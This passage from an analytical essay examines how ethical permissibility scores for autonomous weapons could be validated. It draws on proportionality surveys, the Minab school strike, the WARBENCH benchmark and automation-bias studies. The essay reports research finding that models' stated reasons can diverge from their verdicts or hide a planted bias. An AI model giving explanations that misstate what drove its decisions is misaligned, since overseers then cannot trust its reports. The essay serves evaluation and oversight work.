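Some of the spread may come from the questions. Responding to the headquarters experiment in the Hebrew report, Mordechai Kremnitzer, a law professor who worked on the study of legal experts, attributed the disagreement to the vagueness of the rule, conflicting moral intuitions and different estimates of the military advantage. Different estimates of the advantage aren't moral disagreement. Suppose one officer thinks that destroying the headquarters would save 1,000 lives and accepts 100 civilian deaths, while another thinks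 it would save 200 lives and accepts 20. Their limits differ by a factor of five, but both accept one civilian death for every ten lives saved. Software given each officer's estimate could produce both limits.

The scenario left plenty of room for such differences. In it, the attack would have considerable strategic value, but nobody could predict its effect on victory or on A's losses. Kremnitzer recommends expressing the advantage in lives saved wherever possible, even though the estimate is difficult. Testers could do this in their vignettes, or ask each judge to estimate the advantage as well as the limit. The published results don't show how much of the spread would remain.

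Some of the disagreement would surely remain even if the military value were stated in lives saved. The judges would still have to choose a coefficient to convert that value into a number of permitted deaths. Sulitzeanu-Kenan describes this coefficient in the Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals* and says, "Nobody can actually say what this number should be." The hawks and doves might well choose different coefficients.

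Kremnitzer also proposes a stricter rule, under which the realistic advantage must be significantly more important than the harm to civilians. Another suggestion is to stage trials of invented cases, which could supply the precedents that real courts have not. If commanders, prosecutors, defence lawyers and judges argued through fifty strikes on convoys and published their reasons, later panels could compare the six trucks with those cases. Panels trained on these precedents would probably agree more, but part of that agreement would come from the training, so it would be only as sound as the first fifty decisions.

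### Clear cases and acceptable ranges

Testers could also use only the clear cases. Responding to the findings, Statman and Sulitzeanu-Kenan say that experts can reliably recognise plainly excessive harm. They suggest that the drafters of the 1977 treaty may have had only such cases in mind. The commentary on the treaty that Gisel quotes similarly distinguishes situations that leave "no room for doubt" from those that give reason to hesitate.

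The experiment gives a rough idea of where clear cases begin. Among the people who named a limit for the headquarters, at least three-quarters of both the academics and the officers would accept an attack expected to kill 30 civilians, and at least three-quarters of both groups would reject one expected to kill more than 500. Software that refused the first attack or permitted the second would contradict most of these experts. But this leaves the range from 31 to 500 deaths unsettled, and most of the difficult decisions probably fall there. It also ignores the people who would accept no deaths. And the figures apply to a headquarters, so a tester can't use them for six trucks, which are worth much less.

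The commentary adds that where there is reason to hesitate, "the interests of the civilian population should prevail." Testers could use this rule to label every case, marking a strike as permissible only if a large majority of judges accepted it and as "not permitted" otherwise. The drone would then hold fire near the hospital unless nearly everyone thought the strike acceptable. Someone still has to decide how large the majority must be. With a threshold of three-quarters, the academics' limit for the headquarters would be about 50 deaths, and a stricter threshold would lower it.

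Statman and Sulitzeanu-Kenan point out that holding fire can also do harm, because it can leave a country's own civilians exposed to attack and help an enemy carry out an unjust plan. They suggest that states might hold fire in doubtful cases when their survival isn't at stake, but follow their best judgement when it is. If they are right, the correct label for the strike on the trucks depends on how the whole war is going, which neither the drone's sensors nor a short vignette would normally show.

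A looser test would accept any answer within the range of expert opinion, in line with the reasonable commander standard. For the headquarters, software with a limit between 30 and 200 deaths would fall within the officers' middle half, and software with a limit of 1,000 would not. Such a test can catch extreme software, but it would pass two programs even if one accepted more than six times as many deaths as the other. The boundaries are also arbitrary. About half of the officers who named a limit fell outside the middle half, and it would be odd to fail software for giving an answer that many qualified officers gave. Widening the range to include their answers would let in much more permissive software.

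The law gives testers some checks that don't require a limit on acceptable deaths, such as whether the software is less likely to strike empty trucks than full ones. The experiments suggest that panels with different politics would accept such checks, since experts tend to accept more deaths for a more valuable target, and hawks and doves respond similarly to many facts. But software that follows a hawk's judgement and software that follows a dove's could both pass these checks.

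### Judging the process or the person

Amichai Cohen, a law professor at the same institute, draws a different lesson in a response printed with the Hebrew report. Cohen describes a view that states deliberately left "excessive" vague because the proportionality rule was never meant to set a number. On this view, the rule protects civilians mainly by making commanders take care. Cohen notes that international criminal courts have rarely convicted anyone of violating proportionality, and only where the attacker had also failed to take precautions.

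Cohen would therefore assess what an armed force does before and after an attack. Beforehand, it should gather the information a reasonable commander would, plan the attack to reduce harm, warn civilians where possible and leave the decision to whoever knows most about the likely effects. Afterwards, it should investigate independently whenever civilians die. *Procedural Aspects of Proportionality* similarly argues that such procedures make people more aware of the value of human life and give armies an effective way to control their soldiers.

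Testers could see from the drone's log which precautions it took, and they would probably agree about that far more often than about numbers. Statman and Sulitzeanu-Kenan also think that the duty to cause no more harm than necessary can protect civilians when it is unclear whether an attack is proportionate, but they call for research on whether people apply that duty reliably.

A sound process can still end with a bad decision. The drone may take every precaution and then predict that destroying the trucks will kill forty patients. Cohen's procedure leaves the final weighing to a well-informed person. An autonomous weapon makes that decision without such a person, so its designers must set the limit on such deaths in advance, and they face the same disagreement about it as everyone else.

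People who investigate an attack afterwards know how it turned out and have to disregard that when they judge the decision. Broude and Levy (2019), in *Outcome Bias and Expertise*, tested whether people can do this. As Furze (2019) reports in *How do you judge tough military decisions?*, they gave participants three invented cases, one based on a 2009 air strike on stolen fuel trucks in Kunduz, Afghanistan, which killed up to 142 people. All participants got the same facts about the decision, but some were told that no civilians had died and others that some had. People in every group were more likely to call the attack unlawful if told that civilians had died.

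Israeli students with combat experience showed the least of this bias, and Australian officers also did comparatively well. This favours using experienced judges, at least to decide whether an attacker acted properly. However, Levy warns against simply handing such reviews to experienced officers, because they can also be overconfident. Software testers can avoid the bias by not telling judges the outcome, but that is hardly possible in a public inquiry into a widely reported strike.

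The researchers behind the headquarters experiment have since moved further away from numbers. *Unreliable protection* had already cast doubt on the protection that proportionality gives civilians. *In Bello Proportionality* (2022) argues that the disagreement also casts serious doubt on experts' ability to offer practical guidance, and proposes looking at proportionality through virtue ethics, which judges actions by the character they express. A reviewer might then ask whether a commander had taken the patients' lives seriously, instead of whether four deaths were too many. Two commanders could reach different decisions about the trucks and both deserve approval. A drone has no character to assess, so the reviewer would have to ask this about the people who set its limits and chose to launch it.

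## Do judgements of written cases apply to machines in combat?

The officers, academics and voters in these experiments judged strikes from written descriptions. A vignette states how many patients are in the hospital and what the trucks are carrying, and usually leaves the reader to imagine a human attacker. The drone is a machine that has to estimate the number of patients from its sensors and databases, so even a unanimous verdict on the written case may be a poor guide to what the drone should do.

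### A pilot, a drone and an AI

Malle, Thapa Magar and Scheutz (2017), in *AI in the Sky*, tested whether people hold machines to the same standards as a human pilot. In three surveys, participants read about a planned missile strike on a terrorist compound. The strike would put a child's life at risk, but cancelling it would risk a terrorist attack. The decision fell to a drone pilot, an autonomous drone or an AI.

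Participants applied the same norms to all three, and more than 80 per cent said the strike should go ahead. But once they learned what the pilot or machine had decided, they assigned blame differently. Malle and colleagues think this is because people more readily see a pilot than a machine as part of a social structure, which can justify the pilot's actions. For example, a reader might excuse a pilot whose superiors had approved the launch, but not a drone that launched with the same approval.

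Malle and Scheutz (2021), in *May Machines Take Lives to Save Lives?*, found the same pattern when they summarised the research. People apply the same norms to humans and machines when asked how each should decide, but judge their decisions differently afterwards. Malle and Scheutz suggest that this is because people can imagine what the human experienced and find justifications in it, but can't do so for a machine. Testers should therefore ask participants whether the drone ought to fire, rather than how they feel about a drone that has fired.

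The finding about shared norms covers only the respondents who were comfortable making moral judgements about the machine they were asked about, 72 per cent for the AI and 51 per cent for the drone. A panel chosen in the same way to judge drones would leave out roughly half of the potential judges, including anyone who thinks it makes no sense to judge a drone morally.

Other experiments suggest that the norms for humans and robots aren't always the same. In an earlier study by Malle's group, a repairman or a repair robot in a coal mine could divert a runaway train, killing one miner to save four. Forty-nine per cent of participants thought it wrong for the repairman to divert the train, but only 13 per cent thought it wrong for the robot. Fifteen per cent thought it wrong for the repairman to do nothing, compared with 30 per cent for the robot.

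In *May Machines Take Lives to Save Lives?*, an earlier paper with the same title as the 2021 chapter, Scheutz and Malle changed the story so that hitting the one miner slowed the train. Among the 199 participants, the difference between judgements of the human and the robot disappeared. About 36 per cent thought it wrong to divert the train and 16 per cent thought it wrong not to, whether a human or a robot made the decision.

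The strike on the six trucks is more like the first version, because the patients' deaths would be a side effect. People might therefore judge a drone more leniently than a pilot for striking, and more harshly for holding fire. But the evidence is thin. Scheutz and Malle warn that some readers may have misunderstood the first version, and that their own version put more emphasis on the lives saved, so they can't be sure which change made the difference. Both stories are also about rescuers in a mine rather than attackers in a war. And the answers depended on which agent people judged first, so testers should show the pilot and the drone to separate groups.

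### What officers think of autonomous strikes

Officers know more than most people about how weapons fail, so they may react to autonomy for different reasons. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey of senior officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges. Each officer read nine descriptions of a new AI-enabled military technology in a large war and rated how much they trusted it. The descriptions randomly varied nine features, including autonomy, precision and the number of civilian casualties. Lushenko's summary for the Modern War Institute, *Trust but Verify*, reports nearly one hundred usable responses from a convenience sample.

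On a scale from 0 to 1, the officers' average trust was 0.59 when the technology was fully autonomous and 0.68 when it shared control with a human. Trust was also lower than 0.68 when a human operated the technology manually, so more human control didn't always increase trust. Full autonomy reduced trust further when the technology carried out strikes.

Civilian casualties affected the officers' trust more than autonomy did. The highest level of civilian casualties reduced trust by 0.31 compared with the lowest, over three times the effect of full autonomy (0.09). One officer distrusted any system that could kill one or two thousand civilians to save at most two soldiers, but would accept civilian casualties "if it saves at least as many US soldiers".

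These ratings can't serve as reference judgements, because Lushenko defines trust as the expectation that a technology will perform reliably, and distinguishes it from a view about whether its conduct is legitimate. An officer could trust a drone to hit the trucks every time and still think the strike wrong. Lushenko also warned in an earlier article, *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* (2023), that officers can approve technologies they don't trust. Testers therefore have to ask about permissibility directly.

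Younger respondents might give different answers. When Lushenko repeated the survey with nearly 500 officer cadets, they trusted the technology more than the senior officers did. They were also more willing to work with less accurate systems, particularly when those systems contributed most to the mission.

### Should a score copy the difference?

Suppose 70 per cent of a panel approves the strike on the trucks when a pilot decides, and 50 per cent of a similar panel approves it when the drone decides. Whether the software should reproduce that gap depends on the reasons for it.

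If the gap comes from blame, the software shouldn't reproduce it, because a pilot's panic may reduce the blame for bombing the ward without making the strike any more permissible. The same applies if people excuse the pilot because they can imagine being in the cockpit.

If judges reject the drone's strike because they expect it to hit the wrong building, their objection concerns accuracy. Testers can give them the measured error rates of the drone and the pilot, and see whether they still judge the two strikes differently. If the drone is less accurate, its software should include the extra risk to the patients when it calculates the expected harm. Lowering the strike's score further because a machine carries it out would count the same risk twice.

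Some judges may still object after testers have dealt with blame and accuracy, for example because they agree with Skerker and colleagues that soldiers have not accepted the risk of being killed by a machine. A developer who leaves that objection out of the score should say that "permitted" means the strike would be permissible if a person ordered it.

### Paper and simulators

People may also choose differently when they have to act. Christen, Narvaez and colleagues (2021), in *Trolley dilemma in the sky*, put 172 students and 75 cadets from the US Air Force Academy at the controls of a simulated drone. In the military version, the drone fired a missile at five suspected terrorists, and the participant then learned they were friendly soldiers. The participant had ten seconds to redirect the missile to a place where it would kill one person instead. In three successive missions, this person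 was a peer, a commander and a family member.

Other participants faced the same choice while fighting forest fires, with firefighters in the path of a water missile. In a control version, they only chose whether to photograph five people or one.

Participants were less likely to sacrifice the one person the more valuable that person was to them. This pattern was much weaker in the firefighting group than in the military group, although both groups chose between one life and five. A panel's verdict may therefore depend on the scenario's setting as well as the number of lives at stake.

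The experiment is limited as evidence about strikes. Christen and colleagues did not give anyone the same dilemma on paper, so their results can't show what the simulator changed. Only 22 cadets and 53 students flew the military version. These participants didn't select the target or decide to fire, and the lives at stake were those of their own soldiers, commander and family, not those of enemy patients.

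Most direct comparisons of written and simulated dilemmas come from civilian studies of trolley-like cases, and their results conflict. Francis, Howard and colleagues (2016), in *Virtual Morality*, found that people were more willing to kill one person to save many in virtual reality than in writing. Francis, Terbeck and colleagues (2017), in *Simulating Moral Actions*, found the same when they used a robotic device to simulate the force needed to push someone. But *Contextualizing sacrificial dilemmas within Covid-19 for the study of moral judgment* describes a virtual-reality study in which 90 per cent of people diverted the train, much as people do on paper. The review *Moral dilemmas in virtual reality* also describes the results as conflicting.

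No simulation reproduces the fear of combat, and Lushenko acknowledges that the officers' survey did not reproduce the anxiety and lack of sleep of a real crisis. This matters less for the drone than for a pilot, because a calm officer is the better standard for judging the drone.

A simulator is more useful for the information it gives the judges. The writer of a written case has already decided that the building is a hospital and that four patients are inside. In a simulator, an officer acting as judge could watch the drone's sensor feed, notice an ambulance arriving and ask for another pass before deciding. Testers could let the officer pause the simulation for as long as necessary, so the officer would have the drone's information without the pressure of combat.

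### When judges have seen the machine's answer

Officers in combat may also receive advice from a machine. *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) examines how such advice affects moral judgement. For three months, 62 US cadets worked in a command simulation, 41 with a humanoid robot as their adviser and 21 with a person.

The cadets then read about a war in which they had to divide the deaths between soldiers and civilians. Their five options ranged from sacrificing all the soldiers, with about six million deaths in total, to sacrificing all the civilians, with about four million. After choosing, they received a recommendation to minimise total deaths, and 30 of the 62 changed their answers. The share who changed was almost the same for the robot (49 per cent) as for the person (48 per cent).

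The adviser then recommended minimising civilian deaths instead. Of the 30 cadets who had changed their answers, 28 changed them again, and 16 returned to their original answers. Tossell and colleagues had no group that answered three times without advice, so some cadets might have changed their answers anyway. Still, the result suggests that many people's answers to such questions are easy to change.

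Showing officers the software's answer before they judge a case can inflate the agreement rate. Suppose that 60 of 100 officers agree with the software before they see its answer, and half of the other 40 change their minds after seeing it. Agreement rises from 60 to 80 per cent, although the software has not changed. Testers should therefore record the officers' judgements before showing them the software's answer. Records of real strikes can have the same problem if the officers who approved the strikes had already seen the software's recommendation.

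### The strike on the school in Minab

The facts in a vignette are true by definition, so a reader told that a strike will kill four patients can take that as certain. A drone has only an estimate, such as a 90 per cent chance that the ward is empty and a 10 per cent chance that it holds forty patients. The expected number of deaths is also four, but a judge might accept four certain deaths and refuse to risk forty, or the reverse. Testers can address this by showing judges the full estimate. An estimate based on wrong information is a harder problem, as a strike in Iran illustrates.

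On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, missiles hit an elementary school in the southern town of Minab. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a partisan newsletter's summary of a Bloomberg investigation, says that more than 150 people died, at least 123 of them children. Other reports give death tolls of up to 175.

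According to American press reports relayed by the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV in *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), the Pentagon's internal investigation found that faulty intelligence, outdated images and over-reliance on AI contributed to the US strike on an Iranian primary school. Years earlier, American intelligence had identified the site as a military facility. By 2018, commercial satellite images showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. American analysts noticed the change in 2019, but recorded it in a system not connected to the main military intelligence database.

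Some staff at US Central Command, which directed the operation, reportedly relied too heavily on Palantir's Maven Smart System, a platform that combines battlefield intelligence. They had expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent information about potential targets. A Palantir spokesperson said the company is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in the intelligence. It is therefore unclear how much AI contributed. Erfan's headline gives AI as the only cause, but the article also lists old intelligence, old images and staff cuts.

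The Pentagon could help settle the matter by publishing its findings. It opened an investigation in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. Members of Congress called for the results in July, Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*. Three days later, CNN's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026) reported that military leaders had delayed ordering a standard review of the intelligence. On 20 September, Erfan still described the Pentagon's internal review as unreleased. The account of the causes therefore rests on what officials have told reporters.

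### Why agreement can't catch a shared error

The reports describe people using software to help them, not a weapon that chose its own target. Suppose, though, that an autonomous weapon had used an ethical score and the same database. The entry would have listed the site as a military facility, so the software could have returned "permitted". An officer with the same entry could also have approved the strike. A validation study would then have recorded a match, and adding a thousand officers who read the same file would have made the result look stronger.

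Agreement between two judges is good evidence only if they are unlikely to make the same mistake. Suppose that the officer and the software each misidentify 2 per cent of targets. If they use independent sources and their mistakes are unrelated, both will misidentify the same target in 4 cases out of 10,000 (0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004). If both rely on one database that is wrong about 2 per cent of targets, they will agree on the wrong answer in 200 cases out of 10,000.

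If the reports about Minab are accurate, the attacker could have known about the change, since commercial images showed it and the Americans' own analysts had recorded it. That weakens the defence that both verdicts were correct because permissibility depends on what the attacker could have known. The attacker also had a duty to do everything feasible to verify the target, so the moral failure would have come before anyone weighed civilian deaths against military advantage. A vignette that begins by calling the building a military facility can't test for that failure.

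Testers could look for such failures by giving the software only the files and sensor data it would have in the field, and giving the judges the same material plus a recent inspection of the site. Any mismatch between their verdicts would show where the software's information had failed. Testers could also plant an old photograph or two conflicting reports in the software's files and check whether it requested more information before permitting the strike. *Discerning What Matters* tests language models for a similar ability to recognise missing information.

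### Agreement for the wrong reasons

Even when software has the right facts, it can also match the panel by relying on a feature that usually accompanies the facts that matter. If the panel usually rejects strikes near a roof marked with a red cross, a program that only looks for red crosses will usually give the same answer. But it will also reject a strike on an abandoned clinic that still has its cross, and permit one next to a working ward whose sign has fallen down.

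Researchers who study language models distinguish moral performance, which is producing acceptable answers, from moral competence, which is producing them because of the considerations that matter morally. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) uses Haas and colleagues' term "facsimile problem" for the risk that a model imitates moral reasoning without having stable commitments. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar argue that existing evaluations focus mainly on whether models match human judgements, and so may miss the abilities models need in use.

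Testers can check a weapon's verdicts even if it doesn't understand morality, but competence still matters as evidence because no test can include every hospital and every convoy. There is some reason to expect the software to do well in a new town if it permits a strike because the trucks are military and the ward is empty, but not if it relies on red crosses. In UAB Reporter (2026), the philosopher Joshua May and co-authors at Google DeepMind and elsewhere similarly argue that proof of competence is likely to be the best evidence of reliable performance at scale.

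They propose tests that change one detail of a case at a time. For example, whether someone told a lie on a Monday or a Tuesday should make no difference to the judgement, but whether the lie was part of a plan for a surprise party should. The case of the trucks can be varied in the same way.

| Change to the case | What the verdict should do | What a failure would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| The trucks are brown instead of green | Stay the same | The software responds to appearance |
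| The patients and the attacker now share a nationality | Stay the same | It values lives by nationality |
| The trucks are carrying wounded soldiers to the hospital, not ammunition | Change from "permitted" to "not permitted" | It treats any army truck as a target |
| The ward held forty patients but is now confirmed empty | Change from "not permitted" to "permitted" | It responds to the word "hospital" |
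| A recent photograph shows a playground at a listed military site | Change from "permitted" to "not permitted" | It trusts the database over newer evidence |

Testers need both changes that should alter the verdict and changes that should not. A program that always returns "permitted" would pass every test in which the verdict should stay the same and fail every test in which it should change. The program that looks for red crosses would pass the first test but fail the fourth if the cross was still on the roof of the empty ward. Testers also have to write new cases, because published ones may be in language models' training data. They should vary the format too, since May and co-authors report that models sometimes gave opposite answers to the same question depending on whether it was multiple choice or open-ended.

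Asking the software for its reasons would be simpler, and *MOREBENCH* (2025) evaluates how language models reason as well as what they conclude. But the stated reasons may not be the ones that produced the verdict. For example, a drone that reports "no patients detected" might have reached its verdict without checking the ward. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) tested 13 models and found that nearly all of their explanations used the language of the most advanced stages on a scale of human moral development, but some models chose actions that did not fit their explanations. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) says that when researchers plant a bias, models can rationalise it without mentioning it, and that inspecting a model's internal workings can't yet confirm that a verdict rests on morally relevant considerations.

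*Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) argues that earlier studies underestimated language models because open-ended questions did not draw out everything they could say. When leading models wrote marking schemes for moral analyses of cases, they included 83 to 89 per cent of the considerations in schemes written by people. This is good evidence that models can list what matters when asked, but weaker evidence that the same considerations determine their verdicts. The missing 11 to 17 per cent could also include the one that decides a particular case.

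Tests that change one detail avoid this problem because they compare verdicts instead of explanations, and they work for any software, not just language models. But someone has to decide beforehand which details matter. Few people would dispute that the colour of the trucks is irrelevant. It is harder to decide whether the patients' nationality matters, because some judges think a state owes its own citizens special protection. It is harder still to decide whether replacing the pilot with a drone matters. A tester who thinks that only the harm, the target and the military advantage matter would expect the verdict to stay the same, while one who agrees with Skerker and colleagues would expect it to change, so the same software would pass one tester's version and fail the other's.

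## Can validation catch the designers' own assumptions?

If the designers of an ethical score also decide which details matter in its test, the score will usually pass on those details even when the designers are wrong, because the score and the test rest on the same assumptions. This is circular validation, and it can happen without dishonesty. A team that has never thought about some moral feature of a strike will leave it out of the software and probably out of the test too.

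### A flaw that the team's own test can't show

Suppose a team scores possible drone strikes on the expected civilian deaths, the value of the target and the certainty of its identification. The score leaves out whether the strike could wait, although waiting is a precaution that can spare civilians. The team writes 200 test cases, and in every one the drone must fire now or lose the target. A panel of officers judges the cases, and the score matches the panel's judgement on 190 of them, or 95 per cent.

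The team then asks outsiders, perhaps a retired targeting officer and a hospital administrator, to write another 200 cases. In 100 of these, timing makes no difference, and the score matches the panel on 95. The other 100 form 50 pairs. Both cases in a pair have the same trucks, ward and expected deaths, but in one the trucks will be on an empty road in twenty minutes, while in the other they are about to deliver shells to guns that will open fire before then. The panel permits only the strike that cannot wait. The score has the same inputs for both cases, so it gives both the same answer and matches the panel on exactly one case in each pair, or 50 of the 100. Across all 200 cases, it matches the panel on 145, or 72.5 per cent.

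The software and the officers were the same in both tests. Adding more officers to the original test wouldn't have revealed the flaw, because none of them would have seen a case in which it mattered.

The 72.5 per cent figure isn't the score's true accuracy either, because it depends on the share of new cases in which timing is decisive. If that share were only a tenth, agreement would be 0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 50 = 90.5 per cent, and a buyer might think the score was nearly as good as the team had claimed. Separate figures for the two kinds of case are more useful, since they show that the score agrees with the panel 95 per cent of the time when timing is irrelevant but only 50 per cent of the time, no better than chance, when it is decisive.

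### How assumptions enter the test

Validation can miss the designers' assumptions, and the simplest case is a missing attribute. Drinkall's benchmark, for example, leaves out military advantage. A panel that judged only cases written around the benchmark's measures would have little opportunity to object to the omission.

The same weights can end up in both the software and the test if the people who supply them also judge the test cases. The choice of weights matters because, as in the simulated-command example, changing them can reverse a ranking. Suppose an officer tells the team that losing one patient is as bad as letting two trucks escape, and the team builds that ratio into the software. If the same officer later judges the test cases, a high agreement rate will mostly show that the officer is consistent. The team can also bring its own views into the test by recruiting judges who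 share them. For instance, one of the five ethicists who judged GenEth was the project's own ethicist.

Even with independent judges, a team can fit its software to the test by adjusting the software after seeing the results. Suppose it tries twenty versions on the same 100 cases, and each version would match the judges 80 per cent of the time in the long run. Their scores would vary by chance, with a standard deviation of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100), or four percentage points. If the versions' errors are unrelated, the best of the twenty will typically match the judges on about 87 cases. The team would choose that version, but its agreement would fall to about 80 per cent on new cases.

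There is some evidence from psychiatry and criminal justice that results depend on who runs the test. Singh, Grann and Fazel (2013), in *Authorship Bias in Violence Risk Assessment?*, reviewed 83 studies of tools that predict whether someone will offend. They divided the odds that a tool had flagged people who went on to offend by the odds that it had flagged people who did not. The ratio was 6.22 in studies by the tools' designers and 3.08 in independent ones. If a tool flagged 40 per cent of the people who did not offend, these ratios would mean that it flagged 81 per cent of the offenders in the designers' studies and 67 per cent in the independent ones.

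Only 12 of the 104 samples came from designers, and designers may get better results partly because they use their tools more carefully. Still, none of the 25 studies by a tool's designers or translators disclosed that interest. *The predictive performance of criminal risk assessment tools used at sentencing* found that two tools had been validated only by their own developers. *Reliability and Validity of Risk Assessment Tools for Violent Extremism* also calls for independent replication, but stresses that it doesn't allege misconduct.

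Designers of a permissibility score may choose both the questions and the people who answer them. This gives them more room to confirm their own views than designers of a risk tool have, because those designers can't decide who will offend.

### WARBENCH

A benchmark can reduce this problem by dividing the work among different people. In *WARBENCH*, which researchers in Hong Kong and Hangzhou released in March 2026, legal experts write the marking schemes and language models apply them. It tests military plans written by language models, not autonomous weapons.

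Its 136 scenarios come from real conflicts since 1945, with countries, places and weapons anonymised. One resembles the 2008 battle for N'Djamena, the capital of Chad. Rebels on the upper floors of a six-storey building have cut the army's supply route. The building shares a courtyard with a maternity hospital sheltering more than 800 people, and will fall onto the hospital's roof if it collapses. The model must write a plan to reopen the route.

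Three experts in military law wrote the checklists for marking such plans. The proportionality checklist draws on precedents to compare the expected military advantage with the expected harm to civilians. Three language models then apply the checklists and decide by majority vote whether a plan complies with the law. The table shows how often each model complied when a legal constraint applied, how many of the constraints it identified, and how often it refused to answer.

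| Model | Complied | Constraints identified | Refused | Also a marker? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.0% | 90.4% | 8.1% | Yes |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 88.5% | 84.1% | 18.4% | Yes |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.0% | 82.5% | 10.3% | No |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 82.2% | 78.3% | 4.4% | Yes |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 79.0% | 75.4% | 2.9% | No |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 75.6% | 70.1% | 5.1% | No |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 38.5% | 30.2% | 0.7% | No |
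| Phi-3 Mini | 35.0% | 28.7% | 1.5% | No |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 31.0% | 25.4% | 1.5% | No |

The last three are small models that can run on a laptop. Disproportionate force accounted for 38 per cent of violations, and attacks on protected sites accounted for 27 per cent. Asking models to reason before answering raised compliance by an average of 3.8 percentage points for the five that could do this. Compressing the smallest models to save memory made them much worse, and Llama-3.2-3B's compliance fell from 31.0 to 7.5 per cent.

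Poor information also had a large effect. Claude's score for tactical quality fell from 0.84 to 0.52 when the researchers removed 60 per cent of the scenario, and to 0.48 when they replaced 40 per cent of it with conflicting reports. When information was missing, models often relied on simple facts such as troop numbers instead of asking for clarification. The tests took place in January and February 2026, and the leading companies have since released newer models, so the results are now more useful for assessing the method than for assessing current systems.

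The researchers separated writing the checklists from marking the plans because language models are good at following instructions but weak at legal judgement. To test this, they had five models mark plans for 27 scenarios, with and without the checklists, and compared their marks with human experts' verdicts. The models matched the experts 88.9 per cent of the time on average with the checklists, and 71.1 per cent without them. They wrongly marked 6.2 per cent of lawful plans as violations with the checklists, compared with 20.0 per cent without them.

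This is good evidence that the checklists help, though the sample is small. The percentages imply that 13 of the 27 plans were lawful. They also imply that the five models made 15 mistakes in total when using the checklists, and that 11 of these were missed violations, which would be the more dangerous mistakes for a weapon.

### What the separation removes and what it keeps

The checklists prevent a language model from making up its own legal standard as it marks. Using real conflicts also makes it harder for the researchers to invent only cases that suit their scheme. The researchers were testing other companies' models, so they had less reason to want a high score than a team testing its own software.

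But the comparison with human experts mainly checks that the markers apply the checklists properly, which is verification. If the checklists allowed too many civilian deaths and the experts who supplied the correct answers also accepted that many, the markers' answers would still match theirs. *WARBENCH* does not report how often its three legal experts agreed with one another. Experts on the law and ethics of war set very different limits on acceptable deaths, so a different three might have written a stricter checklist.

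Another problem is that all three markers are also among the nine models under test, and a model might favour plans that resemble its own. Under the majority vote, a model needs support from another marker to approve its own plan, but the markers could share a preference. The researchers could have used Gemini to replace any marker whose own plan was being judged, since Gemini matched the experts about as often as the other markers did.

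The prompt in the N'Djamena scenario also gives away part of the answer, because it includes instructions to address the presence of underage fighters and the proportionality of an attack near the hospital courtyard. A model can then get credit for identifying issues that the prompt has already named, even though the drone would have to notice the hospital without being told.

A checklist can also miss a danger that its designers did not foresee. DeepSeek's plan for this scenario banned tank fire at the building, to avoid bringing it down on the hospital. But the plan also had snipers shoot fuel cans on rebel vehicles, and the researchers noticed that some of these vehicles were in the shared courtyard. A marker who checked only for damage to the building could have approved the plan.

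The benchmark's separate score for tactics, for example, omits whether an attack could wait. It gives up to three points each for choosing targets and allocating forces, and up to two each for timing and protecting one's own troops, but the timing points reward good coordination. The legal checklists could cover waiting as a precaution, but only if the experts thought to include it.

### Judges who have seen the score

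Independent authors and markers are less useful if the judges already know what the software decided. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on automated advice more than its accuracy justifies. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied it in 9,000 adults from nine countries. Participants identified aircraft as friendly or hostile, received advice from a supposed AI or human analyst, and could then change their answers, which they did 23 per cent of the time. People who knew a little about AI were the most likely to switch after AI advice, with an estimated chance of 25 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for those who knew least and 16 per cent for those who knew most.

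*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 West Point cadets, given the same task, with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. The cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of trials, against 9.0 per cent for the public. The difference may reflect the cadets' training, but the surveys were three years apart and the researchers didn't test the cause. Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now".

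The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested. If a panel judging strikes responds the same way, telling it that the software has already passed validation could raise the agreement rate. Seeing the software's verdicts could also lower the rate, since both the cadets and the public rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials. Some may have distrusted the AI, while others may have been confident in their own answers.

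People can be swayed even more when they are unsure. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) describes two experiments that simulated drone strikes. Participants briefly saw images marked as showing enemies or civilians, and then had to remember which was which. A robot agreed or disagreed with them at random. When it disagreed, they reversed their answers 58 per cent of the time in one experiment and 67 per cent in the other. In the first, the robot's disagreement lowered their accuracy from 72 to 54 per cent, although it had told them that it could be wrong.

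All these tasks had a correct answer, but the strike on the trucks may not have one. Still, the cadets in Tossell and colleagues' study also changed their moral judgements after advice, and very few said they were simply following the adviser. Testers therefore can't rely on judges to report that the score influenced them. A score that comes with reasons may be even harder to resist. In Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, 57 per cent of participants preferred GPT-4's ethical advice to that of a New York Times columnist.

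The influence can continue after the advice stops. Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, asked people to classify coloured images as healthy or diseased tissue. Some had help from a supposed AI that was always wrong about one type of image. In one experiment, people who used the AI misclassified 37 per cent of these images, and 33 per cent when they later worked alone. People who began without the AI misclassified 7 per cent.

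Officers who had trained with West Point's TEELAWS program might likewise repeat its mistakes from memory when judging its score. Sorting coloured images is much simpler than judging a strike, but it shows that hiding the score may not make a judge independent.

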